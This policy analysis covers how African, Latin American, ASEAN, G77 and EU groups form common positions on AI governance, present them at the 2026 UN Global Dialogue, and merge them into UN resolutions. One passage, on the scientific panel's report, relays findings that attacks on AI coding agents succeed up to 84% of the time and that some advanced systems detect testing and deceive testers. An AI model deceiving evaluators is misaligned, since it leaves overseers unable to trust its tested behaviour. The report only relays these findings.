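Fifteen of the African Union's 55 members sit on its Peace and Security Council. Under its founding protocol, the council acts on behalf of all 55, so the communiqué carries more weight than a statement from fifteen individual states would. But the other forty governments did not adopt it, and their diplomats may feel less attached to its wording.

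In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, a commentary for the Addis Ababa think tank Amani Africa, Dersso and Habu (2026) welcome the communiqué as more realistic than the Council's enthusiastic first discussion of AI in June 2024. They would like the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons and drones, data centres' water and energy use, job losses from automation, and facial recognition surveillance. The criticism is fairest on jobs, which the communiqué does not mention. Ministers did raise the "potential weaponization of AI", but only in general terms.

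They also warn that different parts of the African Union may end up with different policies on AI. The risk is real because the infrastructure department led the work on the strategy, while an advisory group on governance, peace and security has been contributing to the Peace and Security Council's work on AI. The Common African Position is due to go to that Council, whose members will naturally view AI in terms of conflict. The position's planned title also covers democracy and development, so someone will have to make it consistent with the strategy that foreign ministers adopted in 2024.

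Without a finished position, African governments are more exposed to the one-by-one bargaining that Research ICT Africa warns of, particularly the "selective incentives" that outside powers offer to individual governments. The think tank wants cooperation on data, minerals, labour and infrastructure to follow national laws and the African Union's strategy rather than be settled in bilateral talks under pressure. The argument is persuasive for states with little to offer on their own. But a government with valuable minerals or a planned data centre may do better from a private deal, at least in the short run, and a non-binding strategy gives it little reason to refuse one. Research ICT Africa recognises part of this problem, since it calls for a binding common framework and for governments to honour the strategy at home.

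Even after a position is finished, the African Group's ambassadors in New York and Geneva would have to turn it into amendments and agree on who defends them before it could affect a UN negotiation. Since the group's chair changes monthly, a long negotiation needs a coordinator who stays in place, such as an ambassador the group appoints for the subject or a member of the African Union's staff.

### Latin America and the Caribbean

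Latin American and Caribbean governments have no regional organisation like the African Union to adopt a text on AI. Their ministers have instead relied on a series of summits on AI ethics, supported by UNESCO and CAF.

In Santiago in October 2023, ministers used the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) to set up a working group with a view to creating an intergovernmental council on AI for the region. They put Chile in charge of the group, promised to name a contact person in each country, and noted that the region could benefit from coordinated positions on the future of AI.

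A separate summit in Cartagena, Colombia, came closer to promising a common foreign policy on AI. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), representatives of 17 countries undertook to promote dialogue to agree coordinated positions in international forums. Cuba objected to a paragraph thanking several organisations, including the Organization of American States, arguing that some did not represent every country in the region. The drafters recorded the objection in a footnote, so the other countries kept the paragraph and Cuba stayed in the agreement. Any group with one dissenting member can use this easy solution, as long as the objection is not to the main point of the text.

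By the Montevideo summit that October, the ministers' aims had become more practical. They approved a 12-month roadmap with eleven planned products, including studies, training for officials and a method for designing AI rules. The *Declaration of Montevideo* no longer included the intergovernmental council. Ministers kept the working group as a place for "permanent dialogue" and transferred its leadership from Chile to Uruguay.

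Latin American countries agreed on a new roadmap in Santo Domingo on 25–26 June 2026. The OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), a summary in an international database of AI policies, lists the same five themes as before: governance, skills, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. The plans include a group of specialists on AI and disinformation, a playbook for responding to disinformation quickly, an online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. More than 20 countries agreed to the roadmap, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026).

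This programme of joint work could be valuable, especially for small administrations that cannot develop such tools alone, but it is not much of a negotiating position. The summit closed ten days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, so it was an obvious opportunity for the region to agree what it wanted from the UN. The OECD's summary lists no such demands.

Civil society groups and universities prepared a common position. *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), from the international ethics network Globethics, draws on contributions from 30 organisations. Globethics ran a survey, then held an online meeting on 19 June and a meeting in Santo Domingo on 24 June, the day before the ministers' summit. UNESCO co-organised the second meeting, and the Dominican government's technology office supported it (Globethics, *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue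 on AI Governance*, 2026). The same institutions therefore helped with both this paper and the ministers' text, although the two turned out very different.

The organisations wanted binding international rules with a body to monitor them, ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty and a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights. They proposed banning lethal autonomous weapons, mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing based on profiling, with no exceptions for any purpose or user. Much of their argument concerned technological sovereignty, by which they mean regional computing power, independent auditing and the ability to keep skilled people. Federico Lecumberry, a Uruguayan professor of machine learning who did not attend the ministers' summit, told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the governments' agreement. Ministers had used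 the word two years earlier in Montevideo, where they presented their roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty".

The two texts differ because governments have to carry out what they adopt, and some of them would have had to stop things they were already doing. Globethics cites concerns about the use of facial recognition in Argentina, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic. Uruguay hosted the ministers' second summit and the Dominican Republic hosted the third. Campaigners don't have to carry out what they propose, so they can ask for what they think is right and leave governments to work out the consequences.

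The campaigners' text also has a narrower base than its subtitle suggests. The final version lists 18 endorsers, including Globethics itself, so at most 18 of the 30 organisations that contributed endorsed it. None of the 18 is from the English-speaking Caribbean. A diplomat can use the document as a source of well-developed proposals and as evidence of what organised groups in the region want, but should not present it as the region's position.

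### ASEAN

ASEAN coordinates on AI without giving anyone authority to negotiate on its members' behalf. Its charter commits members to take decisions by consultation and consensus, and to "endeavour to develop common positions" in their external relations. Members must therefore try to reach a common position, but they can decide case by case how closely to coordinate.

In 2024, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, mainly for companies and other organisations that design or use AI. It covers topics such as how to assess a system's risks and when to keep a person involved in a decision. It was not meant to guide member states' diplomats in responding to draft UN resolutions.

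In February 2025 the defence ministers issued a joint statement on cooperation over AI in defence. It is closer to a diplomatic text, and it usefully comes from ministries that many conveners find hard to reach. But it concerns cooperation among the members, and the ministers did not use it to appoint anyone to represent them at REAIM or in the autonomous weapons talks. Timor-Leste was not yet a member when the others agreed the two documents.

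This light approach suits a region whose members have very different political systems and relations with China and the United States, because governments that could not agree on a treaty can still agree on good practice. But when a negotiation begins, they have to work out what they want from other countries almost from scratch.

### How agreement weakens

A group can go through all the steps and still end up with a position that has little effect, often because of its wording. In Montevideo, ministers stressed "the power of each country to establish its policies according to its interests". No government could break an agreement containing that sentence. Similarly, a single memo would fulfil the African ministers' instruction to "explore the establishment" of a centre of excellence. Drafters have good reasons to use such phrases, chiefly to keep the support of reluctant members, but a negotiator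 needs at least a few commitments specific enough to show when a member has broken them.

Agreed texts also lose effect when nobody is responsible for following them up. In Cartagena, governments promised to seek coordinated positions through existing regional meetings, but named no official, budget or date. Those in Montevideo did better by giving Uruguay responsibility for the working group and deciding to hold a summit every year. Even so, almost 21 months passed before ministers met in Santo Domingo, long after the 12-month roadmap had expired. There they again decided to meet annually. The April 2026 communiqué assigns most tasks to the African Union's Commission but sets no deadline for the Common African Position.

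Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, told SciDev.Net that the number of documents matters less than how many countries turn their commitments into policy. A common position could be judged in the same way, by counting how many members repeated the agreed wording in their own UN speeches or how many voted in line with it.

The hardest problem is that members also make commitments outside the group. On the same two days as the Santo Domingo summit, the US State Department hosted a meeting in Washington of Pax Silica, its partnership on supply chains for computer chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined as a result, according to Tanner and colleagues, bringing the total to 24. Five of them were Latin American: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Chile had led the region's working group on AI ethics after the Santiago summit, and El Salvador's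 ambassador was about to co-chair the Global Dialogue.

Nothing in this formally conflicts with the Santo Domingo text. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding and concerns supply chains, while the regional roadmap covers topics such as disinformation and skills. But the partnership comes with funding. The State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs service. A government that hopes to benefit will probably hesitate to support a regional text that criticises dependence on foreign technology. This may help explain why "sovereignty" disappeared from the region's declaration, although there is no direct evidence of a link.

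The EU also joined Pax Silica, and Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined as individual countries too. Unlike the five Latin American states, which joined only individually, the EU is less exposed to this problem because it took part as a group and its members already have regular meetings where they can discuss how the partnership fits with their other policies.

China offers a different set of commitments. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an attempt to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Founding members of an organization usually have an interest in its success, so they may be reluctant to back a regional demand that all important work on AI governance take place at the UN.

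A penholder should therefore find out early which members have joined either initiative. Passages on export controls, access to computing power and the choice of institution are likely to be the most sensitive. If some governments cannot accept a sentence, it is better for the penholder to learn this at the first expert meeting rather than when they stay silent at the negotiations in New York.

### Questions for judging a common position

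Someone who receives a common position, or has to decide whether to support one, can learn a good deal from four questions.

- Who adopted it? It is worth counting the governments and checking which are missing. The Cartagena text, for example, represents only about half of the UN's Latin American and Caribbean Group. One of the 17 participants, Curaçao, is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands and has no UN seat.
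- At what level did they adopt it? The minister's portfolio matters as well as the rank. UN diplomats normally take instructions from foreign ministries. In Santiago, participants thanked Chile's foreign ministry along with its science ministry for preparing the summit. In Montevideo they singled out Uruguay's digital government agency, which cannot by itself tell an ambassador how to vote.
- What mandate does the speaker have? The quickest way to find out is to propose a small amendment and see whether the speaker can answer, needs a day to consult, or has nobody to ask.
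- What did the members drop from the draft? The EU's working papers show deletions and additions line by line, but most groups publish only the final text. An earlier declaration by the same ministers is then the best substitute. If a phrase has disappeared, a friendly delegate can often explain who objected to it, and that government is the one to talk to before trying to put it back.

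## How groups presented their positions at the UN Global Dialogue

Governments sent 163 delegations to the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, but only 56 speakers addressed the two plenary segments for governments. The co-chairs apologized to the states that did not get a turn, according to an automatic transcript of the second day, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Many delegations could be heard in the main hall only through a group statement.

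### Speeches and alignments

Delegations signed up for the speakers' list in advance. According to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the first morning, a state speaking for itself had three minutes. Presidents, prime ministers, their deputies and anyone speaking for a group had five, after which the microphone switched off automatically. Any state could also email a full statement to the organisers for publication on the Dialogue's website.

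The time limit affected the two main groups differently. Gabriela González, Uruguay's deputy permanent representative, spoke for the G77 and China. Her written text was about 1,400 words long, which takes roughly ten minutes to read aloud. She skipped some passages and told delegates that the full version would be online, but her time ran out partway through the last of four demands. She never reached the paragraph supporting safe and secure AI, human oversight and respect for international law. Someone who only heard the speech could easily have concluded that the G77 had little interest in safety.

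Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, delivered a shortened version of the EU's text and finished it, but he left out two important parts of the written statement: the demand that the UN's scientific panel work free of outside pressure, and most of the passage on the role of companies, researchers and campaigners. A penholder can avoid these problems by writing a five-minute text from the start and putting the demands near the top. In the G77's text, the demands begin well past the halfway point.

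González spoke on the first morning, before the four thematic discussions, so G77 members had a chance to repeat her points during them. Viola spoke on the second afternoon, after they had ended.

A state can support a group statement in a few seconds by saying that it "aligns itself" with it, which leaves the rest of its speaking time for other points. Lesotho's deputy prime minister aligned her country with the statements of the G77 and the African Group, then proposed a framework for turning scattered public records into data that AI systems can use. She spoke just before González, so she endorsed a speech the audience had not yet heard, presumably because members had already seen the text. Germany's minister also aligned Germany with the EU statement.

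At a discussion with the scientific panel on 19 June, the United Arab Emirates aligned itself with the statements made by Uruguay on behalf of the G77 and by Saudi Arabia on behalf of the League of Arab States. It said it would raise only points that those statements had not covered (UAE Mission to the UN, 2026).

National speakers can also go further than their group. The G77 asked for "innovative voluntary financing options", while Pakistan and Zimbabwe backed UN Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal for a Global Fund for AI. The EU statement does not call for a binding global framework, but Austria's representative did, arguing that voluntary guidelines were not enough. The group texts do not rule out these stronger demands, but other delegations may reasonably wonder how many members share them.

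El Salvador's vice-president cited his country's entry into Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain partnership, as evidence of its commitment to open and responsible governance. El Salvador also belongs to the G77, which regards the UN as the most legitimate forum for cooperation on AI. A government can support both, but other G77 negotiators would want to know which El Salvador will put first if they conflict.

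### What the G77 and the EU asked for

The Group of 77 and China (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". Its July statement presents the main danger as a divide between countries that can shape the technology and countries that can only use it. The group therefore asked for developing countries to have their own computing power, energy, data, research institutions and skilled people, as well as internet connections and access to chatbots.

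They made four fairly practical demands. First, they wanted capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, regulators and public administrations instead of isolated training courses. Second, they wanted AI governance to include financing. Third, they asked that the Dialogue help countries find partners and technical assistance as well as host discussions. Finally, they wanted the Dialogue, the scientific panel and the UN's agencies to work together so that evidence would shape policies that lead to practical support.

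In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union began by pointing out that the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier AI, had reached capabilities that were unimaginable a few weeks or months earlier. It welcomed their use in designing proteins and repurposing drugs, but warned that people could also use them to manipulate and exploit children or to look for weaknesses in power grids. The EU was also concerned about data centres' use of energy and water, financial risks, and generative AI replacing artists and journalists without adequate payment for their work.

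Their requests were more about how to make good decisions than about how to distribute resources. They wanted independent evidence, timely sharing of information about frontier AI, cross-border preparation, and a real role for participants outside government. They described Europe's planned supercomputing centres and offered to share the EU's experience of regulation, but they did not offer to fund computing power elsewhere.

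The G77 and EU positions are compatible in principle. The G77 accepts transparency and human oversight but insists that "concrete support" must accompany them, and the EU wants AI to be widely accessible. Their disagreement over who should shape the process is harder to resolve. The G77 wants member states to remain at its centre, with respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", meaning room to choose their own policies, while the EU treats participation by non-governmental bodies as a key principle of AI governance. A compromise might give these bodies a voice in discussions and leave decisions to states, but the groups did not have to reach one because the Dialogue had no text to negotiate.

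### The regions and the smaller coalitions

The EU was the only regional group to deliver a statement in the two government segments. Lesotho and Uganda aligned themselves with an African Group statement, which the group may have submitted in writing or read out in another session. The head of Libya's Presidential Council, speaking for Libya, said he was conveying his country's views "through a unified African position", but the African Union's members had not yet finished their common position on AI.

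Saudi Arabia's minister spoke only for the kingdom and did not repeat the role his country had played for the Arab states in June. He complained that two countries held 90% of the world's computing power and intellectual property in AI. Four ASEAN members spoke individually. Cambodia's minister mentioned ASEAN's principle-based approach, and Singapore's minister mentioned ASEAN's work on common rules for data, but neither claimed to speak for the association. No CARICOM member spoke in either segment.

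The small island states had no group statement in these segments either. The Maldives' minister partly made up for this by asking the countries that lead in AI to build it "as a bridge, not as a wall", and by saying that on this question his country's voice "speaks for many". He also said that the Maldives was not there to be a footnote, a remark that Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, quoted in her closing speech. Being quoted was a good result for a three-minute slot, but it does not show other delegations what small island states would accept in a negotiation.

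Cross-regional coalitions were better prepared. Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. China promised to use the group to support developing countries. The group made some of the same requests as the G77 but was blunter about geopolitics. It urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that violate international law, a phrase that in UN debates usually refers to sanctions and trade restrictions. It also wanted AI companies to obey the laws of every country where people use their products.

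The G77's text contains no such passage on economic measures. Its members would probably have struggled to agree on one, because several had just joined Pax Silica. States that want stronger language than a large group will accept can often get it through a smaller one.

Switzerland, which chairs the Freedom Online Coalition, presented the coalition's position as part of its national speech. The coalition had adopted a joint statement the week before. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* lists unlawful surveillance, censorship and discrimination among the coalition's concerns. Senegal spoke for a new network of national centres that share expertise on AI. The network's participants include China, Germany, India, Japan and Kenya, which shows that capacity-building can attract support beyond the developing world.

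The US representative, Katie Strickland, argued that governments should speed up the adoption of AI and that voluntary cooperation with industry was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges. Washington wanted to share American AI with partner countries, and she linked this to bilateral diplomacy. She mentioned neither the UN nor the scientific panel in the time she had. China's minister called the UN the primary channel for governing AI, promoted Chinese open-source models and invited everyone to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

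| Speaker | Main requests | Risks mentioned | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| G77 and China | Permanent capacity-building, financing, practical help through the Dialogue, UN coherence | Concentration of AI in a few countries, wider inequality | Member states, through the UN |
| European Union | Independent evidence, protection of children, information-sharing on frontier AI | Harm to children, attacks on infrastructure, environmental costs | Governments with companies, researchers and civil society |
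| Group of Friends | Capacity-building, open models, shared safety tests, no unlawful economic measures | A wider AI divide, effects on jobs and energy | The UN, in a central coordinating role |
| Freedom Online Coalition | Governance based on human rights law | Surveillance, misinformation, weaker democratic institutions | Governments and other participants together |
| United States | Faster adoption, wider use of American AI | Misuse, harm to children, censorship | Governments and industry, voluntarily |
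| China | Equal rights to develop AI, open-source cooperation, capacity-building | "Unforeseen" risks, not specified | The UN, as the primary channel |

The Chinese minister's speech is similar to the G77's, as expected, since China associates itself with the group. The American speech is the hardest to reconcile with the others. The United States and the EU both want to protect children and encourage innovation, but the EU wants a shared international basis for policy, while the United States mainly offered partnerships with individual countries.

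### Two uses of the scientific panel's report

Both main groups cited the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members presented it on the first morning. The panel's 40 experts wrote the report in about six weeks and included only findings they all accepted. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

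The findings covered far more than any one group could use. The experts reported that a few economies control most of the infrastructure and advanced models, and that current AI systems serve only a handful of the world's more than 7,000 languages well. They found productivity gains in particular tasks but no proof that these would spread through whole economies. They also reported attacks on AI coding agents that succeeded up to 84% of the time, and some advanced systems that could detect when they were being tested and deceive the testers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with Ressa, added that no known technical method guarantees that AI will follow human instructions, norms or laws.

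In its statement, the G77 described the report's findings on inequality as scientific confirmation of concerns that developing countries had raised all along, namely that computing power, data and expertise are concentrated and that countries have unequal access to AI and unequal ability to govern it. The group therefore concluded that the next phase of global governance "must focus on implementation".

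The first step of this argument is well supported. Loreto Bravo, presenting the panel's economic findings, stressed that a country may have access to AI tools without the skills, data and institutions to benefit from them, which is very close to the G77's case for building capacity. The argument's conclusion is more political. The panel made no policy recommendations, and its experts also found that independent testing of advanced systems was inadequate, so someone could cite the same report to argue that better testing should come first.

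The EU made little use of the panel's individual findings. It valued the panel mainly as an institution that could provide a "factual baseline" for policy, because political debate about AI was moving faster than the evidence. In its written statement, the EU called it "critical" that the panel work without external pressure or influence. Several of the EU's concerns, such as harm to children and attacks on infrastructure, also appear in the panel's findings, but EU diplomats did not cite the panel as the source.

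The panel will publish new reports every year, so the G77's argument will lose some force if later ones emphasise other problems. The EU's position does not depend on any single finding, but it gives other governments little idea of how the EU thinks they should respond to the evidence. Neither group took up Bengio's warning about controlling AI, so their statements omitted one of the report's main messages. IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings, began its account with the panel's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

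### How the G77's position changed in six months

On 13 January 2026, at the first informal consultation on the Dialogue, the Group of 77 and China (2026) gave a shorter and more general statement. The group already raised its main concerns: digital divides, weak infrastructure, and the need for money, skills and technology. It also wanted the Dialogue to have a "strong intergovernmental foundation" and asked that this principle guide the Dialogue's format, location and participation.

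By July the organisers had settled those practical questions, so the group no longer needed to raise them. It kept the underlying principle in the sentence about member states remaining at the centre. It added the slogan about AI as a development issue, the four demands and the evidence from the panel. New passages covered energy, information integrity and "Data for Development", the idea that developing countries should gain more from the growing data economy.

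The group changed its position on who should pay. In January it wanted money, training and technology to flow "in particular from developed to developing countries". In July it still asked for all three but dropped that phrase, referred to voluntary financing and put more emphasis on cooperation among developing countries. It also dropped the special reference to the least developed countries.

The group may have softened the language to make it easier for richer states to support, or because members such as China and the Gulf states did not want a strict division between donors and recipients. The public texts do not show which. The July version is clearer about what the money should achieve but less clear about where it should come from, which is a drawback for a government that needs outside funding for a computing centre.

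The development slogan also appeared outside the G77. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, opens with almost the same words. But no other speaker in the government segments used the slogan, although many made similar points about computing power and skills. If the G77 hoped to get the slogan into the co-chairs' summary, it needed more members to repeat it.

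### What reached the co-chairs' summary

The co-chairs had to condense two days of speeches and all the written submissions, with help from the chairs of the four thematic discussions. According to the United Nations programme note for the first discussion, remarks from the floor would bring out policy ideas and possible priority actions for the co-chairs to consider. The chairs of each discussion then gave the plenary a report lasting a few minutes.

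Repetition helped in the thematic discussions. Jovan Kurbalija, who co-chaired the discussion on AI divides, reported that 43 speakers had used 12,084 words, including "knowledge" 35 times and "data" 63 times. He said "capacity", "capability" and "context" had stood out. Members who repeat their group's terms in the main hall should therefore also repeat them in the thematic discussions.

The wording of the four areas of "emerging convergence", published by UN ODET, shows how the co-chairs handled each group's demands. In the first, on AI's promise for development, they added that countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. In the second, on divides, they called sustained investment and cooperation essential. In the third, they asked for attention to human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life. In the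 fourth, on international cooperation, they presented the UN as a platform for convening governments and other participants.

The table compares the wording of these four areas with what the groups had asked for.

| Demand | Main supporter | Result in the four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent capacity-building | G77 and China | Capacity-building appears, but not as a permanent commitment |
| Financing | G77 and China | Softened to "sustained investment", with no mechanism or source of funds |
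| Technology transfer | G77 and China | Softened to "access to relevant technologies and resources" |
| A Dialogue that arranges practical help | G77 and China | Missing; the UN is a "convening platform" |
| Coherence across the UN | G77 and China | Changed to coherence among existing initiatives in general |
| Protection of children | European Union | Included |
| Participation by non-state bodies | European Union | Included as "multistakeholder engagement" |
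| Independent scientific evidence | European Union | Missing |
| Preparation for frontier AI | European Union | Missing, apart from a general reference to risks |
| No unlawful economic measures | Group of Friends | Missing |

The G77 had more success with its description of the problem than with its proposed solutions. The second area closely follows the group's account of the AI divide, and the distinction between access and capacity is central to the group's July statement. Costa Rica's minister and the scientific panel had made the same distinction, however, so the G77 cannot claim all the credit. Its requests for specific action came out much weaker, and a wealthy government could endorse the entire second area without contributing any money.

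The EU fared better on participation, because the fourth area refers to multistakeholder engagement and omits the G77's phrase about member states remaining at the centre. The absence of the scientific panel is more surprising, because the G77, the EU and many individual governments had praised it.

Safety is also hard to find in the four areas, although it had its own thematic discussion and Guterres named it first among his priorities. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists that discussion as "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but none of those three adjectives appears in the four areas. The co-chairs may have left safety out because governments agreed on little beyond its importance. Austria wanted binding rules, while the United States wanted voluntary cooperation with industry.

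A demand missing from the four areas may still appear elsewhere in the summary. CADE reports, for example, that it includes calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. A "call" means that at least some participants asked for something, whereas "emerging convergence" is the co-chairs' judgement that views were moving closer together.

No state approved either description. The co-chairs can justifiably say they heard a point often and from different regions, and anyone can check this against the published statements and transcripts. But that doesn't entitle them to claim that governments accepted an obligation, or that delegations that never spoke agreed with those that did. At the closing ceremony, Estonia's co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, promised that the summary would reflect both the convergence and the diversity of views, but the four areas, by design, show mainly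 the convergence.

It is also difficult to tell why the co-chairs chose one phrase over another. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records a complaint from researchers, companies and campaigners who met immediately after the Dialogue that international AI forums do not show clearly how outside contributions shape the results. The same criticism applies to governments' contributions. The co-chairs could address much of it by publishing a short note with the next summary that links each area of convergence to the statements it is based on.

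The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives 3–4 May 2027 as the dates of the New York session and names the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the new co-chairs. Saint Kitts and Nevis belongs to CARICOM, but its ambassador will have to report everyone's views fairly, so Caribbean governments that want a regional position in the summary will need another speaker to present it.

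## How group positions are merged into one UN text

The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue could summarise the speeches in their own words because no state had to approve the result. But any state can call a vote on a General Assembly resolution, so the drafters rewrite it until as few governments as possible have a reason to object. Most of the bargaining takes place in closed meetings, but the UN has published many of its drafts on AI, and comparing them shows roughly what each group gained and gave up.

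### From zero draft to adoption

The President of the General Assembly usually asks two ambassadors, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, to co-facilitate a negotiation. They draft the text together, and other delegations expect them to put aside their own governments' positions. The ambassadors of Zambia and Sweden co-facilitated the Global Digital Compact negotiations in 2024. In 2025, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain co-facilitated negotiations on the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue.

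Merging group positions into one text can take months, as the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows. The co-facilitators first met delegations on 17 January 2025, without a text. After another meeting, they set out the main ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). On 19 March they issued a zero draft, a first full text that no state has yet accepted. Delegations went through it in five readings, meetings where groups propose additions and deletions. The co-facilitators issued a revised draft on 15 May and three more by 17 July.

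Kenya's diplomats represented the Group of 77 and China (G77) throughout the eight months of negotiations, while Iraq read out the group's statements. The G77 acknowledged the Kenyan diplomats' role when it thanked them.

Between meetings, the co-facilitators decide which proposals to include. In a letter of 4 June, published by the United Nations (2025), they described their second revision as a combination of states' edits and "bridging proposals", their own compromise wording for points of disagreement. This gives them a good deal of influence, because a group that dislikes a bridging proposal has to persuade other delegations to reopen it, when by June many delegations want to finish.

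The co-facilitators then test whether the text is ready through a silence procedure, which treats it as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out the fourth revision with a deadline of 1 p.m. the next day. An ambassador who needed instructions from a ministry in Africa or Asia had one working day at most to get them. At least one state apparently objected, because a fifth revision appeared on 1 August and the adopted text differs from the fourth revision in several places.

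Negotiators rarely abandon a draft when a state breaks silence. The objecting state usually names the paragraphs it cannot accept, and the co-facilitators look for a trade among the few governments that care most about those paragraphs. A group with no firm view on them has little influence at this stage.

When the Assembly adopts a text without a vote, delegations can still explain their positions in speeches, for example by recording a reservation or giving their own reading of a vague phrase. These speeches are therefore worth reading alongside the resolution.

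### Wording that closes a gap

Drafters have a few techniques for handling points on which groups still disagree. The examples here come from the final text of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

- Qualifiers limit a commitment. The Secretary-General must arrange staff support for the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", so no government owes the UN any extra money.
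- Language copied from earlier resolutions is hard to oppose because states have already accepted it. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI comes from the title of a March 2024 resolution led by the United States. The passage on enhancing cooperation in capacity-building echoes the title of one that China led that July.
- Ambiguity lets each side keep its own interpretation. The Secretary-General had to choose panel members "with due consideration to nominations from Member States". A government can take this as a promise to treat its candidate seriously, while the Secretary-General remains free to choose someone else.
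- Trades give each side something. The panel's experts serve "in their personal capacity", which protects their independence, but they are "appointed by the General Assembly", which gives governments the last word. The drafts do not prove that anyone exchanged one phrase for the other, but each makes the other easier to accept.
- Postponement moves a dispute to a later meeting. Whether the panel and the Dialogue continue "may be considered and decided upon" when the Assembly reviews the Compact.

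### The Global Digital Compact

*The Global Digital Compact* (2024), a blog post about the second revision, reports that the Compact's co-facilitators issued a zero draft on 1 April 2024 and revisions on 15 May and 26 June. They circulated a third revision on 12 July under a silence procedure that ran until 16 July. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), a post on the same blog, reports that the EU, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and others broke the silence. It calls the attempt "diplomatically unwise", which seems fair, since the EU and the G77 together have more than 150 members.

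The Compact also covers subjects such as internet access, data and human rights online, so the list of objectors does not show who disliked its provisions on AI. The G77 and the EU made their aims for the panel and the Dialogue much clearer the following year, when they negotiated the details.

The Compact retained a commitment to create the two bodies. A UN advisory group had proposed a scientific body and a policy dialogue, and Camelli and de Mooij trace both ideas into the final text. But governments left the hardest questions, including who would choose the scientists and what the Dialogue would produce, to a separate negotiation. They also postponed the question of funding by asking the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity. Because the financing would be voluntary, potential donors would have no obligation to pay. In January 2026 the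 Group of 77 and China welcomed the Secretary-General's report on those options but still demanded financing.

### The African motion

The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation, so it could have failed with the Pact on the day of adoption, 22 September 2024. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) lists Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors. They wanted text against intervention in matters of national sovereignty and in favour of the primacy of intergovernmental deliberation. The United Nations (2024) interpreted this as playing down the role of civil society and companies.

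Russia also objected to the procedure. According to the United Nations record, its delegate, Vershinin, reminded the Assembly of an earlier decision that the Pact should be "agreed in advance by consensus through intergovernmental negotiations" and said this had not happened. The complaint had some basis, since Russia and its co-sponsors did not agree with the text.

The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Mexico supported the motion, which passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* makes clear that states were voting on the African motion, although some reports describe the 143 votes as a rejection of the amendment itself.

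Many developing countries like strong language on sovereignty, and a direct vote would have forced them to choose between that language and the Pact. The motion let them protect the Pact without voting against the language. Because the motion came from Africa, Russia could not easily present the result as a Western victory. African governments probably also wanted to protect other parts of the package, which included a promise to treat Africa's under-representation on the Security Council as a priority.

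The group was not quite united. ABC News describes Africa's 54 nations as opposing Russia, but also lists Sudan, one of the 54, among the countries that supported Russia. The G77 was more divided. China, Cuba, Iraq, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to the news site 1lurer.am (2024). Because abstentions did not count, the African Group could still win without a few of its members if it attracted enough support from other regions.

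### How the panel's forty seats lost their regional quotas

When negotiations on the panel began, the Group of 77 and China wanted governments in charge. In February 2025 the group proposed copying the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, whose member governments approve its main findings line by line. Government representatives would form the plenary, states would elect a bureau with fair regional representation, and independent scientists would do the research in working groups. In March the group "strongly" rejected the co-facilitators' suggestion that a committee select the experts. Speaking for the EU at adoption, Denmark recalled that the EU's priorities had been the panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to participants outside government.

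The zero draft proposed two committees in an attempt to satisfy everyone. The Secretary-General would have appointed twenty experts to one, and the Assembly would have elected forty advisers to the other, with the seats divided equally among the five UN regional groups. The technology industry association CCIA (2025) reproduced the draft with its own suggested changes.

Dividing the seats equally among the regional groups would have given eight each to the Eastern European Group, which has 23 states, and the African Group, which has 54. That is roughly one seat for every three countries in the Eastern European Group and one for almost every seven in the African Group. A group that wants "equitable" representation needs to check how the proposed formula affects its own members.

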